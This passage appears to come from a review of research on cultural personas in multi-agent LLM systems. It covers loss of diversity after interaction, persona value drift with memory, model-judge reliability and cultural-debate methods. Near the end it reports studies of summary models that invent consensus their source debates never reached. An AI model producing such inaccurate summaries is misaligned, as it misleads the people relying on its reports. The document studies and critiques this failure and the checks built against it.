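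The most diverse mixed group scored about 37.8 on diversity, 1.65 points above the best single-model group but more than six points below the human reference. The best-aligned mixed group scored 1.51 points higher on alignment than the best single-model group. Another mixed group beat a comparable single-model group by 3.18 points in diversity and 1.21 in alignment.

These gains compare the best of 1.89 million groups with the best of 18, so a designer who mixed models without such a search should expect smaller gains. Some of the added diversity may not be cultural, because two models would probably give somewhat different answers even if both had the Chinese persona. The test with five Chinese agents used only one model at a time, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. The gains in alignment suggest that mixing did more than add noise, because random differences would tend to move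 agents away from their countries' answers.

Choosing different cultures did little to increase diversity. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a small Gemini 3.1 model, the researchers scored all 11,628 ways of choosing five cultures out of 19. Most choices scored between 20 and 30, and the most diverse scored only 29.2 to 35.5, depending on the model. The researchers also varied the number of agents from 2 to 19, comparing the most diverse set of personas with the most diverse set of real countries at each size. The relative gap was small for very small groups and widened as the groups grew. Adding more nationalities to a group of agents is therefore likely to widen its range of opinion less than adding the real countries would.

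### After the agents saw each other's answers

For the interaction test, Xu and colleagues used one model from each of six families and the same five personas. Before answering a question again, each agent saw the other four agents' previous answers, labelled by culture, but not its own. In the prompt, the researchers described these as answers from people of other cultures and told the agent that it "may consider these answers" before deciding. They repeated this for five rounds.

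The researchers had reason to think diversity might rise. According to social identity theory, meeting outsiders can strengthen people's attachment to their own group and sharpen its differences from others. A Nigerian agent that saw four foreign answers might then have given a more distinctively Nigerian one.

Every group became less diverse after one round, by an average of 1.27 points. Some groups, including the one running on Claude Opus 4.7, then stayed at about the new level. Many of the others kept losing diversity, with some ups and downs, and none returned to its starting point. Alignment generally rose in the first round, but by much less than diversity fell. Alignment showed no consistent trend over all five rounds.

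This is better evidence of influence than the changed answers in Baltaji and colleagues' debates, because Xu and colleagues did not select agents by their answers and counted every question. Asking the same agents again without showing them anything would have changed individual answers, but it should have raised a group's diversity about as often as it lowered it. In that case, the chance of all six groups losing diversity would be 1 in 64.

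The fall was small, though: about a twelfth of the average distance between the 18 groups and the human reference, and about a sixth of the distance for the best group. Most of the missing diversity was absent from the start, because the personas did not express their countries' differences even when they answered alone.

The fall is also well below the noise scores of 4.57 to 15.21, which measure the distance between agents with identical instructions, but it could still be more than chance. A group's diversity is an average over 223 questions and ten pairs of agents, so it should vary much less than those scores from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues give no margin of error for the fall, which would show whether chance could explain it.

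Seeing four other answers might make an agent's own answers less random, and that alone would reduce diversity. If a group starts with a diversity score of 28.75 and a noise score of 10, a drop in noise to about 5 would be enough to lower diversity by 1.27 points, even if the differences between the agents' cultures stayed the same. Running the interaction test on five Chinese agents would show how much noise the other answers remove, but the published noise scores come only from agents that answered alone.

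### Closer to each other and to their countries

Agents can move toward a consensus and also become slightly better representatives of their countries, because the same loss of diversity can accompany either a rise or a fall in alignment. In the example with three agents, pairwise diversity fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when B changed its answers from (4, 1) to (3, 2). If the most common answers in B's country are (3, 2), B had exaggerated its country's position, and the change raises its alignment from 0.667 to 1. If they are (4, 1), B had represented its country perfectly, and the change lowers its alignment from 1 to 0.667.

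When agents move toward each other's answers, they can correct mistakes on some survey questions and lose accurate minority answers on others. On some questions, the five countries have the same most common answer and the agents disagree by mistake, so moving together brings them closer to their countries. On others, one country does differ, and its agent gives up an accurate answer to join the rest. If corrections slightly outnumber losses, average alignment rises a little while some accurate minority answers disappear. The later rounds fit this account, because many groups continued to lose diversity without any lasting gain in alignment, so it is very unlikely that most of the changes were corrections.

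The published scores don't show how many minority answers disappeared, because losing a few sharp disagreements can lower a score as much as losing many mild ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 223 questions had four options and that a group started at the average score of 28.75. Its score would fall by 1.27 points if a lone dissenter at the opposite end of the scale joined the other four agents on four questions, or if a lone dissenter only one step away did so on about 36.

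To find out whether a minority view survives, a researcher could pick the questions on which one country's most common answer differs from that of the other four, and count how often that country's agent gives it before and after seeing the others' answers. Xu and colleagues have published their data, so this may not require a new experiment. They do not report such a count, so their result shows how spread out a group's opinions are, not whether any particular opinion survives. Their groups also never produced a group answer, and the agents never answered in private afterward.

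It is uncertain what would happen if the agents could explain their views. An agent that knows why Nigerians hold a view might defend it better with reasons than with a number alone, or four well-argued replies might move the agent further from it. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let communities of agents interact freely and draw up a constitution together, and found that agents' values were more stable in communities with more diverse values. Their agents differed in personal values, not nationality, so the result may not carry over to cultural personas, but it is a reason not to assume that richer interaction must reduce diversity further.

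### Votes on a public budget

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a more diverse group makes broader decisions. They used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Each of the thirteen invented projects matched one topic in the World Values Survey. For example, the project for religious values was a festival of traditional religious heritage, and the one for migration was a set of language and support centers for immigrants.

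For each of three models, the researchers took the five cultures that had produced the least diverse group and the five that had produced the most diverse one. Each agent independently chose four projects 20 times, giving 400 votes per group. If the five agents had always chosen the same four projects, each would have received 100 votes, while an even spread would have given every project about 31. With Claude Opus 4.7, the least diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects, and the most diverse group spread them much more widely. GPT-5.4 and the small Gemini model showed the same pattern.

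As the researchers admit, the two groups contained different cultures as well as different levels of diversity, so the votes may reflect the priorities of those particular countries. Agents whose survey answers differ more would also be expected to differ more on projects drawn from the same survey's topics. The researchers make a stronger claim in the abstract, that the homogenization caused by agents "narrows the breadth of collective decision-making". The experiment can't show this, because the agents voted without seeing each other's choices. A closer test would have the same group vote before and after exchanging answers, so that its cultures stayed the same.

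A minority can get nothing even when votes are spread widely. Suppose four agents vote for the same four projects and the fifth votes for four others. The votes cover eight projects, but if the money goes to the four with the most votes, the fifth agent's choices receive none. Xu and colleagues recorded the votes but did not apply a rule for choosing the winners.

### Agent-only platforms

Xu and colleagues had in mind platforms such as Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026 on which AI agents write the posts, but no one appears to have measured cultural variety there. The main public archive, which Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, has no field for an agent's country or culture. The closest study is *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which examined 100 days of posts. Language across the platform became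 more varied, while posts within many specialized forums became more alike. Agents that stayed for a long time did not grow more similar to each other. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those in the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in remained active somewhat longer. A forum can evidently become more uniform without any agent changing its views, but these findings concern wording and topics, not cultural values. Agents may also reflect little of their owners' values. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter posts and found a median correlation of only 0.043 across seven measures of moral and political values.

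## Personas that hold many conversations and remember them

Baltaji and colleagues' agents debated a question once, and Xu and colleagues' agents only exchanged numbers. An agent in regular use might talk to many others, one after another, and carry something from each conversation into the next. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) studied this situation in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, using about 1,200 personas they created, each based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey. The personas held 3,895 two-person conversations across cultures and kept a record of what happened in them.

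The researchers distinguish instantiation, which is expressing an assigned set of values at the start, from retention, which is continuing to express those values in later conversations. A persona that never expresses its values cannot stop expressing them later, so a low rate of change does not by itself mean that the values survived.

### From survey respondent to persona

Atif and colleagues used a release of the survey's seventh wave with about 90,000 respondents in 66 countries. They dropped people with missing background details and places with too few respondents, then sampled at random from the rest. Each persona received one respondent's age, country, religion, education, job and similar details, which GPT-4o turned into a 100-word biography with an invented name. Each persona represents a person rather than a national average, so two Indian personas could hold quite different values.

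The researchers described those values using two axes devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from obligations to relatives when they plan their lives.

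Atif and colleagues explained the axes to their models somewhat differently from the map's definition. In their prompts, traditional values cover religion, authority and family norms, survival values cover economic and physical security, and self-expression values cover autonomy, tolerance, trust and creativity. The view in the invented example, that a daughter should stay near her ageing parents, would count as a survival value under the map's definition and a traditional value under theirs.

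Each respondent's answers to ten survey questions placed them high, medium or low on each of two axes, which makes nine possible profiles. For example, a persona might be traditional on one axis and balanced on the other.

The researchers also randomly assigned each persona a communication style, so that no culture would be tied to one way of arguing. Each style combined high or low persuasiveness (how hard the persona tries to win its partner over) with high or low receptiveness (how readily it considers other views before demanding evidence and logical consistency). The style they call "persuasive" has high persuasiveness and low receptiveness, and "receptive" is the reverse. Of the other two styles, one is high on both traits and the other is low on both.

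Each of the five occupational groups had three of the 15 topics. For example, farmers discussed limits on water use, students the cost of higher education, and retired people and homemakers the retirement age. Two personas from the same occupational group but different cultures exchanged private messages about a claim that a member of a social-media group had posted. Messages were limited to 30 words, and conversations averaged 9.59 turns. The personas ran on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash or Gemma-4-E4B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

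### What a persona remembered

Before writing a message, a persona had to estimate its partner's values and rate how compelling the partner's position was. It then chose to adapt, maintain its own position or reject the partner's. It also decided whether to incorporate some of the partner's values in the long run, stay open to them or dismiss them.

After each conversation, Atif and colleagues used a separate prompt to summarize the persona's own turns and these reflections. The summary covered the topic, the course of the discussion, the persona's main arguments and decisions, any change of position, the estimated short-term and long-term effects on each value axis, and whether the persona intended to revise its values. The researchers added each summary to the persona's history and included the history in all its later prompts. They preferred summaries to full transcripts because transcripts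 keep growing and bring irrelevant details into later conversations.

Suppose the Indian persona discusses financial support for homemakers with a Swedish one. The Indian persona's record might show that it defended caring for parents as a family duty, that its partner stressed independence, and that the discussion mildly reinforced its traditional values. If it next meets a Brazilian persona, it reads this record before replying.

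### Most failures came early

A separate model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged the values each persona expressed. It used five labels per axis. On one axis, these were strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular-rational and strongly secular-rational. To measure faithfulness, the researchers compared the label for the first two conversations with the assigned profile. The strict count required a label on the assigned side, and the lenient count also accepted "balanced". They measured drift by applying the same rules to the difference between the first two conversations and the whole history.

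| Model | Faithful, strict | Faithful, lenient | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

On the strict count, more than half of the personas failed to express their profile from the start, and few changed after that. These failures resemble the case in which the Indian agent never says "stay" to the group. But Atif and colleagues didn't ask the personas anything in private, so it is unclear whether conversation suppressed the values or the model would not have expressed them in any setting.

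The drift rates understate how often faithful personas lost their profile, because they are shares of all personas, including those that had already failed. If every GPT-4o persona that drifted had been faithful at first, 1.9 out of 44.2, or about 4% of the faithful personas, lost their profile later. The same calculation gives at most 9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and at most 20% for Gemma-4-E4B, and a loss as high as 20% would not be negligible.

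Some profiles also became much more common than in the survey sample, and others much less so:

| Profile | As assigned | GPT-4o, final | Gemini-2.5-Flash, final | Gemma-4-E4B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Balanced on both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The most common shift, from traditional and balanced values to traditional and survival values, occurred in 12.8% of all GPT-4o personas and about 21% of those on each of the other models. Several profiles that were rare among survey respondents, such as secular-rational values combined with survival values, became more common.

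Atif and colleagues conclude that repeated interactions can distort the distribution of values, but their drift rates suggest otherwise. With GPT-4o, 12.8% of personas moved once and only 1.9% drifted, so most of the distortion was probably there by the end of the second conversation.

The topics may explain part of it, since many concern money and security, such as crop prices, pensions, unemployment benefits and jobs lost to automation. The judge had instructions to consider only explicit statements. A persona with moderate values has good reason to mention security when it discusses pensions, but a religious farmer discussing limits on irrigation has few occasions to mention religion. Conversations average 9.59 turns, with a limit of 30 words per turn, so a persona's first two conversations contain no more than about 290 words of its own.

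### Persuasive style and demographic details

The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each model to find out which personas were unfaithful. An odds ratio above 1 means that personas with a given characteristic had higher odds of being unfaithful than a reference group. The persuasive style had odds ratios of 3.26 with Gemma-4-E4B, 3.29 with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 5.04 with GPT-4o. If half of the reference group were unfaithful, an odds ratio of 3.26 would mean that 77% of persuasive personas were unfaithful, and 5.04 would mean 83%.

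Atif and colleagues suggest that a model told to persuade aims for rhetorical effect and social acceptability at the expense of its assigned values. Their results support low receptiveness as a cause at least as strongly. They list odds ratios for the persuasive, receptive and low-on-both styles, so the reference group was apparently the style high on both. If so, the reference personas were trying just as hard to persuade as the persuasive ones, and differed only in being receptive. Personas low on both were not trying to persuade anyone, but they were also more often unfaithful, with odds ratios of 2.20 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 2.13 for GPT-4o.

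An unreceptive persona has instructions to demand evidence and logical consistency, which a judge could easily mistake for secular-rational values. A designer who makes a dissenter stubborn to protect its view may therefore change the view it expresses.

Personas with a clear position on an axis were faithful more often than the reference group, which was presumably the personas in the middle. The effect was strongest for survival values, with odds ratios from 0.035 to 0.144. The scoring favors personas with clear positions, because two of the five labels match a traditional profile while only "balanced" could match a moderate one. The strict rule counts even "balanced" as a deviation, and the paper doesn't explain how a moderate persona could pass.

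Cultural region significantly predicted faithfulness only with GPT-4o, where Latin American personas were more often faithful. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, lower-class and working-class personas were more often unfaithful, so a simulation could lose poorer people's values more often than those of richer people from the same country.

In another test, Atif and colleagues gave 82 personas only their assigned values, with no biography or other demographic details. Strict faithfulness rose from 44.2% to 71% with GPT-4o and from 44.6% to 68.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only from 32.1% to 39% with Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers infer that demographic details can interfere with how a model expresses a persona's values. For instance, a model might follow a stereotype about the persona's country that contradicts the individual respondent's values.

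However, some of the improvement may come from a different mix of personas. The researchers chose the 82 personas to cover the nine profiles evenly, which would put about a third of them in the middle of the survival axis, compared with at least 41% in the main sample. Personas in the middle are apparently the most likely to fail. Testing the same 82 personas with their biographies restored would show how much of the improvement is due to the mix.

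Separate evidence suggests that models make good use of explicit values. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, turned survey respondents' answers into short descriptions of what each person values. They then had models, including GPT-5.4, predict answers to other survey questions in ten countries and territories. The predicted averages were usually closer to the real ones than those from personas based on demographic details, and the largest gains were in places poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value descriptions made only a modest difference.

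Abels and colleagues thus give designers a reason to add values to a persona, though not necessarily to remove everything else. For the Indian agent, a few sentences about what this person thinks children owe their parents would probably be a better start than "Answer as a person from India." These personas only answered survey questions, so the study doesn't show whether such a persona would also keep its values in conversation.

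### Whether conversation does little harm

Strict drift between 1.9% and 6.4% suggests that one-on-one conversation hardly affects a persona's values once it has expressed them. The personas never faced a majority, because they met one partner at a time and successive partners did not necessarily agree with each other. Asch's students made few errors against one opponent and roughly ten times as many against four, so low drift in pairs is weak evidence about the Indian agent in its group of five.

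Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, tested a situation closer to the group of five. Their target agent read the answers of five others to questions about one value, such as how much it matters to preserve one's public image, and then answered the same questions. The researchers instructed some of the five to endorse or reject the value strongly. A model judge scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers fitted the line

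y = βx + c

Here y is the target agent's score, x is the average score of the answers it had read, and c is a constant. The slope β is how many points the agent's score changes when the others' average changes by one point. Across 56 values, β averaged 0.41 for GPT-4o, so if the others' average rose from 5 to 8, GPT-4o's score would rise by about 1.2 points. The other models' averages ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B. β varied widely between values and was generally higher for agents instructed to be open-minded.

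GPT-4o drifted least of the three models that Atif and colleagues tested, so its stability in that study was not a general resistance to other agents' values. But the two studies differ in more than the number of partners. Liu and colleagues' agents had no cultural values to maintain, and they read answers to the same questions they were about to answer.

Atif and colleagues also took their baseline too late to catch early drift. They used the first two conversations, in which each persona had already read and answered two partners. They would therefore have counted a persona that gave way in its first few messages as unfaithful from the start, not as having drifted. Early changes are plausible because some of Xu and colleagues' groups lost most of their diversity in the first round.

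The overall label also covers the first two conversations, which serve as the baseline. The average persona held 6.16 conversations, so these two make up about a third of its history. (If 6.16 is the total across all three models, they make up nearly all of it.) If a persona changed its values only in its last conversation, the overall label would still reflect about five conversations from before the change. The judge assigned both labels in a single reply after reading the whole history, which may have made them more alike than independent ratings would have been.

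The judge was not very reliable. The researchers compared it with two human annotators on 40 conversations and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The figure was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other. GPT-5.2, the alternative judge, reached only 0.10. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and rely on the contrast between frequent early failure and rare later change.

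A consistent error by the judge could produce that contrast. If Gemini-3-Flash classified most remarks about money as signs of survival values, it would mark many moderate personas as unfaithful. It would make the same mistake about their later conversations, so it would find no drift. The pattern would appear with all three models because the same judge rated them all.

### What memory may have contributed

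The personas had several reasons besides memory to stay consistent. Every prompt restated their assigned values and added that values are "deeply ingrained" and take repeated engagement to change. A persona without memory would have received the same reminder before each message. Atif and colleagues didn't test personas without memory, so they can't show that memory kept the values stable. They could have withheld the records from some personas, much as other researchers have kept agents from seeing their own earlier answers.

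Memory might also have preserved mistakes. More than half of the personas began by expressing values other than their assigned ones, and their records described the arguments they had made. A persona that stayed consistent with such a record would count as stable while continuing to misrepresent the person it was based on.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared copies of a model that talked to each other with copies that did not. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B, half with one private brief about how to divide a budget and half with another. In the runs with conversation, copies with the same brief talked in pairs over 30 rounds. All copies answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. In two scenarios, the total change across the questionnaire's five traits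 averaged 1.68 and 1.63 points for copies that talked, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for copies that had the same briefs but no conversations. The difference is about 0.18 points per trait.

Random variation doesn't explain this difference. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with the models' randomness turned off, the copies that had held no conversations gave identical answers both times, while the answers of those that had talked still changed by 1.23 and 1.09 points. So 30 rounds of two-person conversations can change an agent's answers even on subjects it hasn't discussed.

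Much of the effect did not require a partner. Copies that wrote a similar amount alone changed by 1.45 and 1.43 points, about three-quarters of the gap between copies without conversations and copies that had talked. The remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Jang and colleagues found a similar result with sealed monologues.

Zheng and colleagues' evidence on memory is suggestive at best. Their agents normally kept a structured memory of their conversations, roughly like the records in Atif and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers replaced it with verbatim excerpts, the combined effect of the briefs and conversations grew from 0.49 to 1.71 points in one scenario and from 0.65 to 0.96 in the other. This would fit the idea that a summary steadies an agent, but each condition had only three runs, too few for any result to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.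 Both versions also had some form of memory, so the comparison cannot show what would happen without one.

### Communities with more varied values

Huang and colleagues report that values are more stable in more diverse communities, so meeting agents with different views could help an agent keep its own. But they also say in their abstract that extreme diversity causes instability.

The researchers formed communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on Llama-3.1-70B. In some communities every agent had a similar orientation, such as tradition and security. In others the agents' values were spread across ten basic types, and control communities had no assigned values. The researchers asked each agent to infer its own values from stories rather than giving it labels. A language model wrote the stories, which were based on 84 ethical dilemmas the researchers had prepared and reflected particular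 values. Some agents had one main value and others had two compatible ones.

The agents then spent 25 rounds inviting each other to one-to-one conversations on any subject. Each had a conversation memory with five slots, and older material was summarized and merged as new conversations came in. Every five rounds, the researchers gave the agents a short values questionnaire.

The results section contains no figures from these questionnaires, so readers can't tell how large the stabilizing effect was or how much variety was too much. But it reports that agents with similar values tended to talk to each other. This could make values look stable merely because an agent that can choose like-minded partners rarely has to defend its values. Atif and colleagues' personas could not choose their partners.

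Most of the published numbers are about the next step, in which each agent proposed two rules for its community. The researchers classified the highest-rated rules by political philosophy. In the control communities, nearly 90% followed Rousseau in emphasizing cooperation and the common good. In communities with assigned values, 80.3% did, and another 15.7% followed Locke in stressing individual rights and fair procedure. Agents that valued power or security leaned more toward Hobbes, with rules about order and hierarchy. Communities whose agents had two values each proposed 20% to 30% more high-quality rules than those whose agents had one.

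Assigned values therefore affected what the agents proposed, even though four-fifths of the top-rated rules were of one kind. The agents could comment on each other's proposals but did not vote on them, so no community had to decide whether to keep a rule that only a few members wanted.

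## Cultural agents told to find common ground

In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents regional personas and had them work toward one answer that favors no culture. They call their strategy "seeking common ground while reserving differences", so the answer should in principle keep some of each culture's particularities.

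### Two rounds and a summary

The personas are much more detailed than a prompt like "Answer as a person from India." The Western agent is an urban planner in Amsterdam, the East Asian agent is a computer science student from Guangzhou, and the African agent is a public health worker in Nairobi. The Middle Eastern agent runs a catering business in Amman, and the South Asian agent is an engineer in Chennai who lives with his parents. Each persona also lists values, such as filial piety for the student and moral duty for the engineer.

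Tan and colleagues wrote 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and traditions. One is about what people usually eat for breakfast. GPT-4o answered each draft question from five cultural perspectives, and the researchers dropped any question that produced nearly identical answers, so the agents start with different views that discussion could erase.

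In the first round, each agent answers according to its culture without seeing the others' answers. In the second, it reads the other four answers, labelled by culture, and revises its own. It is told to align its response with the others' examples, look for "a general answer to the question" and "maximize overall agreement". It must also end by summarizing the actions and examples it shares with other cultures. Tan and colleagues describe this step as abstracting culture-specific details into general principles. A summary model then merges the five revised answers into one, without voting or ranking.

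The second-round instruction asks for common ground but does not mention keeping differences. If the engineer's first answer was idli (steamed rice cakes), he could follow the instruction by changing it to "a grain dish". The researchers want the summary model to preserve "complementary cultural insights", but it receives only the second-round answers, so it could not restore the idli.

### How the answers scored

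Judges gave each final answer one of six labels: no cultural bias, Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern, or other. Tan and colleagues judged the answers in two ways. In the first, eight models each labelled every answer, and the researchers averaged the results. In the second, a panel of judges with different cultural personas voted. The table shows the percentage of answers judged free of cultural bias when GPT-4o answered in English.

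| Method | Average of eight judges | Panel vote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.6% | 69% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.8% | 69% |
| Ordinary debate | 39.5% | 59% |
| Cultural debate | 57.6% | 86% |

Ordinary debate, without cultural personas, scored lower than no debate. The cultural version scored highest with all three backbone models and in both languages, though sometimes by a small margin. With Qwen3-8B in Chinese, the panel's score rose from 73% to 75%, a difference of two answers. The researchers ran each test only once.

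The judges disagreed enormously about the same answers:

| Judge | Direct answer | Cultural debate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% |
| Mistral-Large | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 11% |

Among the judges, Llama labelled 89% of the cultural-debate answers Western and GLM4 labelled 1%. The method increased bias according to DeepSeek-R1's labels. The largest gain came from GPT-4o, which was judging its own answers. The average gain would fall from 10 points to 6.6 without GPT-4o as a judge.

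Tan and colleagues introduced the panel because single judges were inconsistent. But every judge on the panel was GPT-4o, so the vote can't correct for that model's own tendencies. Ties also count as "no bias", so an answer would pass if two of the five judges chose "no bias", two chose "Western" and one chose another label.

The researchers did not have people rate the answers. Model judges can be a poor substitute for human raters. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared models' ratings of opinion summaries with human ratings and found correlations no higher than 0.4.

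### Whether an unbiased answer contains any culture

When GPT-4o answered the breakfast question directly, it named eggs, toast and cereal, which the judge labelled Western. After the cultural debate, it answered "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm beverage. This removes the Western default, but also leaves out what people eat in Guangzhou, Nairobi, Amman and Chennai. The equivalent answer in the invented example would be that the woman should balance her career and her family, which is hard to object to but leaves open whether she should go or stay.

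The label "no bias" covers both answers that mention no culture and answers that describe several. In the panel's results for GPT-4o in English, Western answers fell from 31 to 13 out of 100, and answers leaning toward any other culture rose from none to one. The other 17 became "no bias", but the label doesn't show how many are of each kind.

In Arabic and Chinese, the method also removed non-Western content. Tan and colleagues tested it on 378 Arabic prompts meant to be culturally neutral, with GPT-5 as the judge. Unbiased answers rose from 327 to 366. Western answers fell from 17 to 5, but Middle Eastern answers fell from 33 to 5, so most of the improvement came from having fewer Middle Eastern answers. In Chinese, other methods gave East Asian answers to 38% to 48% of questions, while cultural debate did so for about 20%. The researchers count such answers as biased because the questions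 do not specify a culture. But many people who ask in Arabic or Chinese would probably find them more useful than general answers.

The researchers also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed, using Qwen3-32B as the only judge:

| Version | Judged free of bias |
|---|---|
| Full method: five agents, two rounds | 80% |
| One round | 53% |
| Three rounds | 64% |
| No common-ground instruction | 61% |
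| No cultural personas | 59% |
| One agent | 60% |
| Three agents | 70% |

The one-round version, in which the summary model works from each agent's description of its own culture, scored lowest. The full method's 80% matches the main result for Qwen3-8B under this judge (GPT-4o's was 77%), so these tests probably used Qwen3-8B, which scored 63% when it answered directly. If so, merging five cultural answers produced a response that looked more biased than a direct answer, and the score improved only after the agents had generalized. A preference for general answers in the judge would explain this, although the one-round summaries may also have dwelt on one culture at the expense of the others.

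Tan and colleagues suggest that a third round lowered the score by smoothing away cultural nuance. This is hard to reconcile with their scoring, because an answer with less cultural nuance should be more likely to pass as unbiased. The agents may instead have settled on one culture's examples by the third round, since they were told to align with each other's examples. The labels of the 36 failed answers would help decide between these explanations.

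The researchers offer two pieces of evidence that their method keeps cultural content. The first is a worked example in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 named hotpot and roast chicken when answering directly, while the cultural debate brought up mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge. The agents from Amman and Nairobi could be expected to mention these dishes, and a single example doesn't show how often such details reach the final answer. The second is information density, the number of different content words per 100 characters. It rose from 8.11 for direct answers to 8.65 with the method, so the answers were not padded. However, the measure counts general words such as "carbohydrate" the same as cultural ones such as "mansaf", so the increase doesn't show that the answers kept cultural content.

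### Neutral answers and plural answers

A designer has to choose between neutral answers, which favor no group, and plural answers, which include the views of many groups. Both are reasonable goals, and Tan and colleagues say that they don't consider cultural neutrality best for every task or user.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective to an answer may lower another group's approval of it, and that longer answers are harder to read. Someone who wants a one-line breakfast suggestion for a hotel menu may not want five national traditions. But a chatbot meant to bring several cultures' views to its users needs to include more than one of them in its answer.

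*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes how a model can be neutral without being plural. A model that has learned in training to avoid controversy may give the same middle-of-the-road answer whichever side it has to present, and so represent neither. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured plurality directly, as the share of the viewpoints on a question that a model's answer includes. Models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

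A model could raise that share by listing every opinion it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second measure, validity:

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

H is the set of views that people hold, M is the set of views in the model's answer, and M ∩ H is the set of views in both. Suppose people in the five personas' cities eat five different breakfasts. An answer that names three of them, plus a dish that nobody eats, has a coverage of 3/5 and a validity of 3/4. The answer "a staple carbohydrate" names no specific dish, so its coverage is 0.

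A similar count would show how Tan and colleagues' method treats cultural differences. A researcher could list the dishes, customs and reasons in each agent's first answer, then check which remain in its second answer and which reach the final one, counting separately for each culture. The common-ground step would be responsible for details lost between the first and second answers, and the summary model for those lost later. For questions with an answer key, like those about etiquette in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a researcher can just check whether the final answer is correct.

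The tally would need some judgment about quality. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how models attach a "single story", a one-dimensional account, to a group of people. If ugali were the only African detail in any of the final answers, the tally would count Africa as represented, though only by one dish from one part of the continent.

### What summaries lose and what they invent

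Tan and colleagues did not test their summary model separately, but there is evidence from summaries of human opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected opinions from people in the United States, 1,000 on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life. Participants said whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Eighteen models summarized the opinions, and a judge model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

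All 18 models captured the self-described minority's opinions less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. This may be partly because these participants often wrote hesitantly ("I'm not sure"), which gives a summary less to capture. But most models also did worse on opinions that a statistical method had flagged as unusual, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

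These gaps are modest, and a model summarizing five agents may do better, because a lone dissenter then supplies a fifth of the material rather than a thousandth. Neutrality scores on the same benchmark varied by only about 0.02 between models, while representativeness scores varied by 0.05 or more. A summary model's neutrality score would therefore be a poor guide to how well it represents the people it summarizes.

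A summary can also report agreement that never happened. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, had agents on a simulated crisis committee argue over a fixed budget. The summary model's prompt pushed it toward consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The record supported only 28.8% of the sentences in its summaries of high-conflict debates and 18.3% in its summaries of low-conflict debates. Another model judged whether the sentences were supported, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

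Masłowski and Chudziak then had the checking model send unsupported sentences back for revision, for up to three attempts. This raised the supported share to 61.7% in high-conflict debates and 58.6% in low-conflict ones. When a summary still fell short of 95% supported, the system issued a divergence report instead, listing the unresolved claims and the sources in conflict. It did so in 75% of high-conflict cases and 60% of low-conflict ones. In a survey of 33 people, two-thirds found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic. In a deadlocked case, though, respondents trusted the divergence report more, rating it 3.27 against 2.45 on a five-point scale.

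Checking sentences against the record would not by itself protect the Indian agent's view. A summary could leave out that agent's arguments, report the other four agents' arguments accurately, and still have a supported share of 100%. The divergence report is more promising because it gives the system an acceptable way to finish without agreement, which Tan and colleagues' agents and summary model did not have.

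### Negotiation as a game

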